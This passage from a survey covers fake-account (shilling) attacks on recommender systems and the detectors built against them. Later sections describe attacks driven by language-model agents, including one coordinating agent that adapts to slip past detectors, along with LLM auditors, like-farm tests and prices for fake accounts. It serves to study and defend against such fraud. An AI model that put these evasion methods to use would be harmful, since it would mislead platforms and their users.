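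Later detectors were trained on more types of attack, and *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) covers 14. AdaBoost trains a series of weak classifiers, each concentrating on the examples that the previous ones got wrong. Sundar and colleagues say that this helps with the shortage of fake examples, which biases ordinary classifiers towards labelling every account genuine.

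*Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) argues that user-focused detectors recognise only the signatures of known attacks and may miss new or mixed ones. Adding more known attacks to a detector's list doesn't solve this problem. The paper's method looks for changes in the items' embeddings instead. Operators also rarely have reliable labels to train on, which Sundar and colleagues say is why most newer detectors don't use them.

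### Finding fakes without labelled examples

Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, criticised existing detectors for low precision and for needing a lot of training data, and offered two statistical methods as simpler alternatives. The better known, which Mehta and Nejdl (2009), in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, developed further, uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA summarises a large table by the few patterns that account for most of its variation. Here the patterns are over users:

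1. Put each user's ratings on a common scale by subtracting the user's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Put a zero in every empty cell.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of users varies together, which gives a table with a row and a column for every user.
3. Find the first few principal components of that table. Each component gives every user a weight, and users who share a widespread pattern of taste get weights well away from zero.
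4. Square each user's weights on these components and add them up.
5. Flag the $r$ users with the smallest totals.

The method relies on fakes resembling one another more than they resemble any group of genuine users. Their shared pattern produces a component, but usually a weak one, because a component's strength depends on how many accounts share the pattern as well as how closely they agree. Suppose the genuine users fall into three groups of 300, each with its own taste, and members of the same group have an average correlation of 0.1 with one another. Each group produces a component with a strength of about 1 + 299 × 0.1 ≈ 31. Ten identical fakes, uncorrelated with everyone else, produce one with a strength of 10. The first three components therefore describe the genuine tastes, and the fakes have weights near zero on all three.

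By the same arithmetic, the method can fail when fakes are too alike. Forty identical fakes would produce the strongest component, with a strength of 40, and would have the largest totals instead of the smallest. Fakes with short random profiles are much less alike. If each rates 50 of 1,682 films, any two share only one or two filler films on average.

The operator also has to choose $r$, the number of accounts the method flags. If there are 30 fakes, setting $r$ to 50 flags at least 20 genuine people, and setting it to 20 misses at least ten fakes. On a site with no fakes, the method still flags $r$ people. *Detection Of Shilling Attack In Collaborative Filtering Recommender System* combines PCA with a measure of data complexity. As Sundar and colleagues describe it, PCA first sorts the users into suspects and others, and then the method measures how hard it is to tell the two groups apart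 by their RDMA, profile length and similar features. If this is hard, many of the suspects are probably genuine, and the method changes their labels.

Other methods divide the users into two clusters by the same features and treat the smaller cluster as the attack. They also don't require guessing the number of fakes, but they always produce two clusters, so they flag the smaller one even when nobody is attacking.

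PCA did very well against the standard attack recipes, and an engineer interviewed by Data Skeptic in 2025 still described it as a way to find profiles with unusually high correlations. Cheng and Hurley (2009) showed how to evade it in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*. They designed an attack on recommenders that group users with similar tastes. Its profiles have little in common with one another, and an attacker can easily disguise them from PCA while keeping them effective. The DePaul group had recommended these systems as a defence, but Cheng and Hurley argued that the systems had looked robust only because nobody had designed an attack for them.

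### Detection as a hypothesis test

The features above are educated guesses about what gives a fake away. Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009), in *Statistical attack detection*, treated detection as a problem in statistics, with two competing hypotheses about each profile: a real person produced it, or an attack recipe did. If the operator knows how likely each source is to produce any given profile, the natural test is the ratio

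$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{fake})}{P(x \mid \text{genuine})}$$

and the operator flags the profile if $\Lambda(x)$ exceeds some threshold. A classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, states that no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate. The test is therefore a yardstick for all other detectors, and it also shows which parts of a profile carry the evidence.

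An operator can sometimes detect a fake account from its choice of filler films alone, without looking at the ratings it gave them. If a fake rates each film with probability $\varphi$, and a share $\pi_i$ of genuine users have rated film $i$, then the presence of film $i$ in a profile multiplies the likelihood ratio of fake to genuine by $\varphi / \pi_i$, under the simplifying assumption that accounts choose films independently. With $\varphi$ = 6%, a fake profile has about 100 ratings, close to the average for a real MovieLens user, so its length doesn't distinguish it. But a film that 1% of users have rated multiplies the ratio by 6, and a film that 40% have rated multiplies it by 0.15. If the site has 600 films that 1% of users have rated, a genuine user will have rated about 6 of them and the fake about 36.

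The attacker can remove this evidence by choosing each filler film as often as genuine users rate it. Then $\varphi$ equals $\pi_i$ for every film, and every factor is 1. A cruder version, the average-over-popular attack, draws filler at random from the most popular films, for example the top 20%. This removes the surplus of obscure films but leaves the profile with none at all, which is also a clue. A genuine user who rates each of those 600 films with probability 1% has only about a 1 in 400 chance of rating none of them.

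Hurley, Cheng and Zhang reached a similar conclusion. They found that statistical tests easily detect standard attacks. Attackers can build effective attacks that escape all the earlier detectors, including PCA, but a carefully designed statistical test can catch those too.

If the choice of films no longer helps, the operator can still examine the ratings and how they correlate. People who love one horror film tend to love others, and an attack that draws each rating separately doesn't reproduce this pattern. A fake profile must also contain a high rating for its target film, T, but this is weak evidence unless the operator knows the target, because every real profile contains a few high ratings for films that could be targets. Suppose 0.5% of genuine users have given T a 5. If the operator knows that T is the target, a 5 for T multiplies the likelihood ratio of fake to genuine by 200. If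 any of 1,682 films could be the target, the same rating adds only 200 ÷ 1,682 ≈ 0.12 to a ratio that averages 1 for genuine users.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

The usual reply is that an attacker must weaken the attack to avoid detection. Williams argued that the known attack recipes work well because researchers reverse-engineered them from the recommendation algorithm, so an attack that departs from them should have less effect. The attacker would then need more accounts, and a larger attack is easier to notice in other ways, such as by a sudden burst of ratings. Sundar and colleagues similarly argue that an effective attack must have certain traits, which detectors can look for.

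In user-based filtering, a fake that is statistically identical to a genuine user should have only about as much influence as a genuine user. An average-attack profile is powerful because it resembles a very large number of people at once. Real people don't, so an account that rates like one of them influences only users with similar tastes.

Most measurements show that disguising fake accounts weakens the attack, but the size of the loss varies a lot. Giving the target a 4 instead of a 5 reduced the bias in Williams's experiments, though it might hardly matter for a film whose ratings were already low. Sundar and colleagues describe the loss from noise injection as slight but observable. Making the Leg-UP attack look more realistic cut its reach against one recommender by about two thirds, though the remaining reach would still satisfy most sellers.

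Other evidence goes against the reply. Sundar and colleagues rate filler from popular films as much more effective than filler from the whole catalogue, which makes sense because popular films give a fake account more ratings in common with each user, so the disguise would not weaken the attack. The copied profiles in the Dublin group's early experiments kept a real person's choice of films, ratings and correlations, and still worked as attacks. An operator could search for near-duplicates of existing users, but the attacker could respond by mixing ratings from several people.

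Hurley, Cheng and Zhang left open whether a fake profile can be both effective and statistically identical to a genuine one. This may well be impossible for a popular film, where a few fakes with ordinary influence would have little effect among hundreds of genuine raters. It is more plausible for an obscure film, because fakes with no more influence than real users can still outnumber its genuine raters.

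## Detectors that look for groups of accounts

An attacker whose fake accounts rate like real people needs many accounts, and most or all of them have to rate the same target. Group detectors look for what accounts have in common, so they can catch fakes whose individual profiles look ordinary.

### The traces a group leaves

Suppose 50 fake accounts all rate the same ten obscure films to promote them, and 1% of genuine users have rated each film. Any two fake accounts then have all ten films in common. If genuine users chose films independently, the average number of these films that any two of them had both rated would be 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001. In practice people with similar tastes choose similar films, so two horror fans might share one or two obscure horror films, but they are unlikely to share all ten.

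Researchers often treat the ratings table as a graph, with a node for every user and item and a link for every rating. All 500 possible links exist between the 50 fake accounts and the ten films, compared with only about 6% of possible links in the smaller MovieLens table. Researchers call such a densely linked group of users and items a dense block.

Timing can also reveal a group. If a film normally gets one rating a month and then gets 50 in a week, someone may be promoting it, though a television broadcast could cause the same jump. An attacker can avoid the burst by spreading the ratings over months, but must then wait longer to profit.

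A group with only one target is much harder to detect. Everyone who rated T has T in common, including Ben and Cy, and the fakes don't need to share anything else. Most of the tests below use five or ten targets, so their fakes are easier to find than those of a seller with a single product.

### Spreading similarity and suspicion

In 2005, Su, Zeng and Chen, in *Finding Group Shilling in Recommendation System*, described companies and "click-clubs" that raised sellers' ratings for a fee. These services divided the list of targets among their members, so two members might have no target in common. Su and colleagues therefore gave each user some credit for items similar to the ones that user had rated:

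$$w'_j = w_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{sim}(i,j)\, w_i$$

Here $w_j$ is the user's rating of item $j$, or zero if the user hasn't rated it, and $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the correlation between the ratings of items $i$ and $j$.

Suppose there are four targets. One fake account gives the first two a 6, the top rating in the data Su and colleagues used, and another gives the last two a 6. The two accounts have no similarity at first. But other members of the group have rated the targets in other combinations, so any two targets have a correlation of, say, 0.9. After the spreading step, the first account's values for the four targets are 11.4, 11.4, 10.8 and 10.8, and the second's are 10.8, 10.8, 11.4 and 11.4. The two accounts now look almost identical. The method then clusters the users and flags large, tight clusters as suspicious.

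Su and colleagues tested this on ratings from EachMovie, an early film recommendation site. Removing the suspected accounts cut the average prediction error from 1.088 to 1.049 when each fake attacked all ten targets, and from 1.085 to 1.047 when each attacked five. They don't report how many fakes the method caught or how many genuine users it removed. All their fakes rated the same 100 films as camouflage, an overlap that a careful attacker would avoid.

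Ten years later, in *Catch the Black Sheep*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues proposed spreading suspicion from known fakes to other accounts through the items they reviewed, whatever attack strategy the fakes use. In a simplified version, one known fake has a suspicion of 1 and everyone else starts at 0. Each film takes the average suspicion of the people who rated it, and each person then takes the average suspicion of the films they rated. If the known fake rated two targets and a blockbuster with 100 raters, the blockbuster's suspicion is 0.01 after the first step.

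| Account | Films rated | Suspicion after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected fake | Both targets, blockbuster | 0.28 |
| Dee, a genuine fan of the first target | First target, blockbuster, one other film | 0.11 |
| Another genuine user | Blockbuster, two other films | 0.003 |

Further rounds spread suspicion to fakes that share no target with the known one, but they also increase suspicion of bystanders like Dee.

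Later researchers got very different results with this method. In *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020), Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues found that it caught only 1.3% of the accounts labelled as fraudulent on the review site Yelp, and 25% of those in Amazon film and TV reviews. In *SemanticShield* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues added simulated fakes to a MovieLens table, and the method caught 95% of them. Much of the gap is probably because the simulated fakes all pushed the same five items, while people who write fake reviews on Yelp may be working for many different businesses.

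### Training a recommender and a detector together

GraphRfi, the system that Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues built, reduces the influence of suspected accounts instead of removing them. It trains a recommender and a detector together:

1. Each user starts with a list of features, such as the spread of their ratings, the time between their first and last reviews and the length of their username.
2. A graph neural network, a model that passes information along the links of a graph, combines these features with information about the items the user rated. It produces an embedding for each user and predicts ratings.
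3. A classifier takes the user's embedding and the average error of the predictions for that user's ratings, and estimates the probability that the account is fake.
4. In training the recommender, each rating counts in proportion to the probability that its author is genuine.

The two parts share one training objective:

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,i) \in E} P(u \text{ genuine})\,(\hat r_{u,i} - r_{u,i})^2 + \lambda \, L_{\text{fraud}}$$

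where $E$ is the set of ratings, $L_{\text{fraud}}$ measures the detector's mistakes and $\lambda$ sets how much they matter. In the one-number model, three fakes raised Ana's score for T from 1.0 to 3.4. If the detector gave each fake a 10% chance of being genuine, her score would rise only to 1.5.

The prediction error can mislead the detector, just as RDMA did in Ana's table. Once the fakes have pulled the prediction for T up to 3.4, their ratings are closer to it than Ben's and Cy's are. The other features have to make up for this.

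On Yelp, GraphRfi found 99.2% of the accounts labelled as fraudulent, and 98.9% of the accounts it flagged had that label. Its rating predictions were 15.5% more accurate than those of ordinary matrix factorisation when the training data included all the fraudulent accounts, and 0.8% more accurate when it included none of them.

The Amazon result, an F1 of 0.976, is harder to trust. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues labelled reviewers as genuine if more than 70% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as fraudulent if fewer than 30% were. GraphRfi's input features include the same votes, so unless the researchers left them out for this dataset, the detector could infer the labels from its input. The rule would also label an honest reviewer with unpopular opinions as a fraudster.

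### Asking a language model whether the items fit together

Most attack methods choose filler items at random, by popularity, or by their effect on the embeddings, without regard to what the items are. A random attack on a clothes shop might produce a fake customer who buys a toddler's raincoat, a bowling shirt and bridal shoes. SemanticShield, which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2025, looks for such incoherent histories.

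Running a large language model on every account's history would take a lot of computation, so SemanticShield first screens accounts with two simpler tests. One uses PCA to find accounts that closely resemble at least one other account, and the other finds accounts with a high share of unpopular items. If either test flags an account, a language model uses the titles and descriptions of its items to judge whether a real person would have chosen them. SemanticShield treats all other accounts as genuine.

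Li and colleagues first used Llama 3 70B as the auditor. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for correct verdicts and for clear reasoning that agreed with those verdicts, and penalized it more for missing a fake user than for accusing a genuine one.

Both models were tested against six attacks on film, news and Amazon clothing data. There was one fake user for every 100 genuine users, and each fake had an average number of interactions. The table gives the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate, both averaged over the six attacks.

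| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 21% / 16.8% | 34% / 44.2% | 26% / 31.7% |
| *Catch the Black Sheep* | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| GAGE (clusters accounts in a graph) | 40% / 24.9% | 83% / 5.3% | 89% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA (looks for collusion) | 59% / 10.1% | 81% / 17.1% | 65% / 7.7% |
| Llama 3 70B as auditor | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99% / 0.24% | 100% / 0.51% |

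The older detectors' results varied widely by attack type, which their averages don't show. On the film data, GAGE caught all the fake accounts from bandwagon attacks and none from random attacks, while DGA-MFCA caught all of those from random attacks and 28% of those from bandwagon attacks.

SemanticShield never audits an account that passes both low-compute tests, so a fake with mostly popular filler items and no near-identical account would go undetected, however odd its choices were. None of the six attacks tested used a language model to write the profile, and such an attack can choose items that make sense together.

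### Combining graph, text and timing

Agent4SR, the attack that gives each fake account its own language-model agent, makes the accounts differ from one another. Gu, Liu and colleagues call it AgentSA in the published version, *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026). The attack starts from the target item, works out what kind of person would want it, and picks a varied set of such people for the accounts to imitate. In an earlier version, *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), two detectors were substantially worse at spotting these fakes than at spotting fakes from other attacks. The agents also write reviews, but the researchers didn't test whether the accounts could be detected from the review text.

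*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) presents a detector for such profiles. It uses a graph of users, items and reviews, with a timestamp on every link. A neural network produces an embedding for each user, using the time between events to help weight each link. The detector combines this embedding with numerical summaries of the user's reviews and of the items reviewed. It also uses the sequence of gaps between the user's reviews, because accounts in one campaign may post in bursts.

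Swarup and colleagues tested TH-GNN on MovieLens, Amazon books, Amazon clothing and Yelp, with attack sizes of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The table shows results averaged over the four datasets and three sizes.

| Attack | TH-GNN detection rate | TH-GNN false-alarm rate | TH-GNN F1 | Best other detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94% | 3.2% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Bandwagon | 91% | 3.5% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
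| AUSH | 88% | 3.8% | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| GraphAttack (computed on a stand-in) | 87% | 4.1% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Agent4SR | 83% | 4.4% | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Every detector did worst on agent-written profiles. A classifier using only rating statistics had an F1 of 0.85 on random attacks but 0.68 on Agent4SR.

Swarup and colleagues also removed parts of TH-GNN to see what each contributed. At a 1% attack size, F1 fell from 0.872 to 0.821 without timing, to 0.830 with a simpler graph network and to 0.839 without text. Text mattered much more for detecting Agent4SR than for detecting AUSH. The timing result is hard to interpret because the researchers, not real attackers, chose when the fake accounts posted. An attacker who knew about the detector would spread the reviews out over time, a case Swarup and colleagues leave to future work.

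The fake accounts may also have been unrealistic. According to the paper, each had a review budget of 10% of the catalogue. For Amazon books that would be 15,200 reviews per account, while the average customer in the data wrote about nine. At that rate, even the smallest attack would have added about eight times as many reviews as all the genuine customers wrote. But the paper also describes Agent4SR as writing 10 to 20 reviews per account, so it is unclear what data the detectors were given. The targets came from the most popular tenth of the items, which few attackers would need to promote.

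The paper's comparison with SemanticShield is weak evidence against that system. Swarup and colleagues say that SemanticShield compares a user's reviews with those of the average genuine user, and that it does poorly on MovieLens because the dataset has no reviews. But the published system reads item titles and descriptions and needs no reviews, and Li and colleagues got their best results on MovieLens.

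### The effect of rarity

Precision falls as fakes become rarer, and TH-GNN's rates for Agent4SR show how far. With a detection rate of 83%, a false-alarm rate of 4.4% and 1,000 genuine users, the numbers are:

| Fakes | Fakes caught | Genuine users flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 44 | 49% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 8 | 44 | 16% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 4 | 44 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 230 | 191 | 44 | 81% | 0.82 |

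The first three rows are the attack sizes that Swarup and colleagues tested, and none comes near their reported F1 of about 0.82. To get that figure from these rates, a test set would need about 23 fakes for every 100 genuine users, but the paper describes no such test set. The results for the 1% attacks have the same problem, since a detection rate of 89.6% and a false-alarm rate of 4.1% would give an F1 of about 0.30, but the paper reports 0.872. Either the scored accounts included many more fakes than the attack sizes suggest, or some of the figures are wrong.

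For each attack, TH-GNN's average false-alarm rate is identical to three decimal places on all four datasets, and so is the gap between its detection rate and its F1. The datasets cover film ratings, book reviews, clothing reviews and restaurant reviews, which would normally produce more varied results. Until someone repeats the experiments, TH-GNN's scores are weak evidence of how well the method works.

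The rarity of fakes affects other detectors too. The next table assumes each detector's published rates would stay the same as fakes became rarer. The rates come from different tests, so the table doesn't rank the detectors.

| Detector and data | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision, 10 fakes per 1,000 genuine users | Precision, 1 fake per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Catch the Black Sheep*, films | 95% | 1.59% | 37% | 6% |
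| GraphRfi, Yelp | 99.2% | 0.47% | 68% | 17% |
| SemanticShield, clothing | 99.7% | 0.51% | 66% | 16% |
| SemanticShield, films | 100% | 0.07% | 93% | 59% |
| TH-GNN, Agent4SR | 83% | 4.4% | 16% | 2% |

GraphRfi's published precision of 98.9% comes from data in which 30% of the users were labeled as fraudulent. At the same error rates, an operator with one fake per thousand users would find that five out of six flagged accounts were genuine. These false positives would be a serious problem if the operator banned flagged accounts, but only a minor nuisance if it asked them to confirm a phone number.

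### Groups that respond to detection

The accounts in the attacks above follow a plan fixed in advance. AGAS, the attack in which one agent coordinates a group, changes its plan if its accounts seem to be attracting suspicion. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* tests AGAS and three other attacks against five detectors. The table gives the F1 scores on the smaller MovieLens dataset. PoisonRec is an older attack that learns by trial and error.

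| Detector | PoisonRec | AgentSA | AgentAttack | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on profile statistics (the DePaul group's) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| DHAGCN (graph neural network) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| PCA | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GAGE (group detector) | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| MD-CBA (group detector) | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The results were similar on the other four datasets, with F1 between 0.29 and 0.35 against AGAS and between 0.67 and 0.93 against the other attacks. The designers' explanation is that only the least suspicious accounts push the target, while others build up ordinary histories or stay inactive, which weakens the shared pattern that group detectors rely on.

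The size of the drop is doubtful, however. The paper's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about a third to a half of the tested accounts were fake, but the attacks added fakes equal to 0.5% to 3% of users. The same figures imply that the statistics-based classifier flagged about 58% of genuine MovieLens users in the AGAS test, but only about 5% in the PoisonRec test. Better-disguised fakes would explain why the classifier missed more of them, but not why it flagged over ten times as many genuine users.

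Results for the same detector also vary between papers. MD-CBA and DGA-MFCA appear to be the same method, since the papers that use these names cite the same article for it. Against PoisonRec on the larger MovieLens dataset, Li and colleagues found that it caught every fake user with no false alarms, but in the AGAS experiments it caught only 60% of them.

The AGAS experiments didn't include SemanticShield or TH-GNN. SemanticShield's audit might flag incoherent choices, but AGAS's accounts rate popular or related items that a normal user might choose, and many of the accounts might never reach the audit. TH-GNN's timing signal would probably be weaker against a campaign that slows down when it meets resistance.

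### New attacks and missing labels

*LoRec* (2024) studied recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. It found that detectors trained on bandwagon attacks improved protection against those attacks but failed against a data-poisoning attack that looked different. To address this, *LoRec* adds a language model's general knowledge of how fraudulent profiles look.

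There is some direct evidence that SemanticShield transfers to attacks it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues tested it on two, GOAT and FedRecAttack, and it caught between 96.7% and 100% of the fakes, with false-alarm rates no higher than 0.51%. Both attacks compute their profiles from interaction data, as most of the training attacks do, so an agent that chooses items for their meaning would be a harder test. Swarup and colleagues ran each attack separately, so TH-GNN's scores don't show how well it transfers. They expect it to need regular retraining as language models improve.

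Nearly all these experiments also rely on simulated fakes, because public ratings data rarely comes with a list of accounts the platform has confirmed as fake. Like Williams, the researchers assume all the original users are genuine. If the original data already contains fakes, the detector learns to classify them as genuine, and catching one counts as a false alarm.

The Yelp data comes closest to real evidence, but its labels come from Yelp's own review filter. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues counted a user as fraudulent if the filter had marked any of that user's reviews as fake, and as genuine otherwise. GraphRfi's score therefore measures how well it reproduces the filter's decisions, and catching a paid reviewer whom the filter had missed would have lowered it.

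## Field tests and market studies from outside the platforms

Simulations leave out most of what protects a live service. A real shop or video site filters suspicious activity, combines several signals in its recommendations and can change its methods at any time. Outsiders can't see these defences, but researchers have tested them by running small attacks on live sites and by buying fake engagement to see how much survived. Others have studied the markets where sellers pay for reviews.

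### An attack on five live sites

In 2017, Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tried to change the lists that YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn show next to an item, such as "People who viewed this item also viewed". These lists are a simple kind of item-based collaborative filtering. The service counts how many visits included both items, called co-visits, and divides by a number that depends on how popular the two items are:

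$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i, w_j)}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of co-visits and $w_i$ is the number of times people viewed item $i$. In the method YouTube's engineers had published, $f$ is $w_i \times w_j$.

The division keeps very popular videos from filling every list, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to promote an obscure one. Suppose the last video on video A's list has 2,000 views, of which 100, or 5%, were co-visits with A. The attacker's video has 1,000 views and no co-visits with A. After 53 fake co-visits, its share is 53 out of 1,053, or just over 5%, and it replaces the video with 100 genuine co-visits. A's own views don't matter, because they divide both scores equally.

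Yang and colleagues picked 40 items at random on each site, 20 to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating how each site's lists worked and then three weeks making fake visits from a single computer. To demote an item, they promoted the items ranked just below it until it dropped off the list.

| Site | Effect on the average promoted item |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Appeared on the lists of more than 200 other videos |
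| eBay | Appeared on fewer lists than on YouTube, and a smaller share of attempts worked |
| Amazon | Gained places, but only on the lists of slow-selling products |
| Yelp | Appeared on the lists of more than 20 other restaurants |
| LinkedIn | Appeared on about 15 more lists |

The 200 YouTube videos already had over 600,000 views in total, about 3,000 each, before the promotion. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many people saw or clicked on the videos afterwards.

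They also don't report how long the effect lasted. The lists changed one to two days after the fake visits, and successful placements were still being counted when the three weeks ended. If real visitors clicked on the promoted videos, their genuine co-visits might have kept the videos on the lists without more fake visits. If few people clicked, the videos may have dropped off.

Real people saw the altered lists, so for ethical reasons Yang and colleagues kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies. A larger attack might have set off defences that these didn't. They also left out lists based on purchases, because they would have had to buy the products. Amazon replaced the view-based list with a purchase-based one once a product had sold about five times in a certain period, so the test provides little evidence about its popular products. YouTube had begun using a deep-learning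 recommender, which they didn't test.

This attack needed very few accounts because the lists counted visits rather than people, which let one account contribute many times. Ten accounts were enough on eBay, which gave much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors. Yang and colleagues suggested limiting how many co-visits each registered user can add to a pair of items, which would force an attacker to open many accounts. They also suggested showing view counts as ranges, because attackers use the exact numbers to plan. In their simulations, ranges 2,000 views wide reduced the attack's reach by about 40%.

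### Buying fake engagement to see what survives

Other researchers have paid commercial sellers of fake engagement and watched what the platform did. For *Paying for Likes?* (2014), De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues set up 13 empty Facebook pages whose description asked people not to like them. They promoted five pages with Facebook advertisements and ordered likes for the other eight from four "like farms", which charged between $15 and $190 per 1,000 likes. Two of the eight orders never arrived.

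*Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, gives a corrected total of 4,453 likes delivered by the farms. Facebook terminated only 74 of the accounts behind them. Most farms delivered their likes in sudden bursts, but BoostLikes, the most expensive, delivered them gradually. Its accounts also had many friendships with one another, as real people's accounts do. Facebook terminated one of the 621 BoostLikes accounts.

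Ikram and colleagues tested the kind of group detector that Facebook used, which looks for accounts that like the same pages at about the same time. On the more careful like farms, it wrongly flagged many genuine users. A classifier that used what accounts posted on their own timelines did much better, with a precision of at least 99% and a detection rate of 93%.

The advertisements brought another 1,769 likes to the empty pages, from accounts that had liked far more pages than typical Facebook users. De Cristofaro and colleagues found no direct proof that these accounts belonged to like farms, but farm accounts may click on advertisements to look like ordinary users. If so, a platform's data could contain fake activity on items for which nobody bought it.

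The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has run the longest series of such tests. Its latest report, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), describes a test on seven platforms between September and November 2025. The researchers bought about 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views for posts they had written themselves, and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. They put the cost at €252, though they give the same total for a separate test with advertisements.

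| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks, 2024 | Fake engagement still online after four weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | Not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 100% | 68% or 83% |

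TikTok has two figures for 2025 because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give one in their table and the other in their text.

They report that platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This is an unweighted average of the seven platforms' removal rates, so it doesn't mean that half of the 30,011 accounts were removed. Without VKontakte, a Russian social network, the average is 43%.

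Bluesky deleted more than half of the fake accounts, but all the engagement they had delivered stayed online. Deleted accounts could also still influence a recommender if it keeps learning from their likes. Outsiders can't tell whether any platform's recommender does this.

Reporting fake accounts rarely helped. An early edition, NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*, found that more than 95% of reported accounts were still active three weeks later. In 2025 no platform removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts within five days. TikTok removed fake activity only from the posts that the researchers pointed out to it.

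### What a fake account costs

Most services ask new users to enter a code sent by text message. Sellers with large stocks of SIM cards or virtual numbers will receive these codes for their customers for a fee, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices daily. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper that introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

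An attack size of 1% on a service with one million users requires 10,000 fake accounts. The next table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Average over | Price per verification | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Shopify | $0.08 | $800 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | $1,100 |
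| Amazon | $0.12 | $1,200 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |

The platform rows are averaged over countries, and the country rows over platforms. The index's *Methodology* page gives a typical price of around 50 cents, at which the attack would cost $5,000. In most places, a company selling a profitable product could easily afford verification.

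SIM cards are expensive in Japan and Australia, and both countries require photo ID to buy one. These barriers protect a service only if it requires local phone numbers. Otherwise, an attacker can register accounts wherever verification is cheapest.

These prices are for the verification code, which doesn't always work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If the buyer pays for failed attempts, a 21% success rate raises the $800 bill to about $3,800.

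An attacker can also buy accounts that someone else has registered. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected prices for such accounts. The last column below gives the estimated cost of having 10,000 accounts left after five weeks, if the platform removed them at the rate in the 2025 test.

| Platform | Price per account (euro cents) | Cost of 10,000 | Cost of 10,000 that survive five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
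| Instagram | 0.8 | €80 | €100 |
| X | 1.3 | €130 | €720 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | €670 | €1,490 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | €720 | €750 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | €860 | €1,410 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | €1,160 | €2,580 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | €7,150 | €179,000 |

Removing accounts makes an attack much more expensive only when the platform catches nearly all of them. X removed 82% of the accounts, which raised the attacker's cost about five and a half times, but from a very low starting point. VKontakte removed 96%, which raised the cost 25 times.

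An Instagram account costs less than a tenth as much as an Instagram verification code. This may be because the cheapest accounts are leftovers that sellers have already used for other jobs, which would make them easier to detect. The prices are for small orders, and a buyer who wanted 10,000 good accounts at once might have to pay more.

All these platforms have far more than a million users. On a service with a billion users, a 1% attack would take ten million accounts, which would cost about $1 million at ten cents each. Promoting one obscure item takes far fewer accounts. The 25 accounts in Lam and Riedl's smallest attack would cost $3 to verify at the average price for Amazon.

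Shops that accept ratings only from buyers are much more expensive to attack. An attack like Lin and colleagues' would need 4,500 purchases there, costing about $150,000 at $33 each, the average price of the promoted products in the Amazon study below. Verifying the 50 accounts would cost $6. The attacker could save money by choosing cheap filler items or returning purchases.

### The market for fake reviews

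Amazon sellers can also pay real customers for reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. A recruit bought the product on Amazon, left a five-star review and then received a refund through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24. On a typical day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 new requests each, though many people belonged to several groups.

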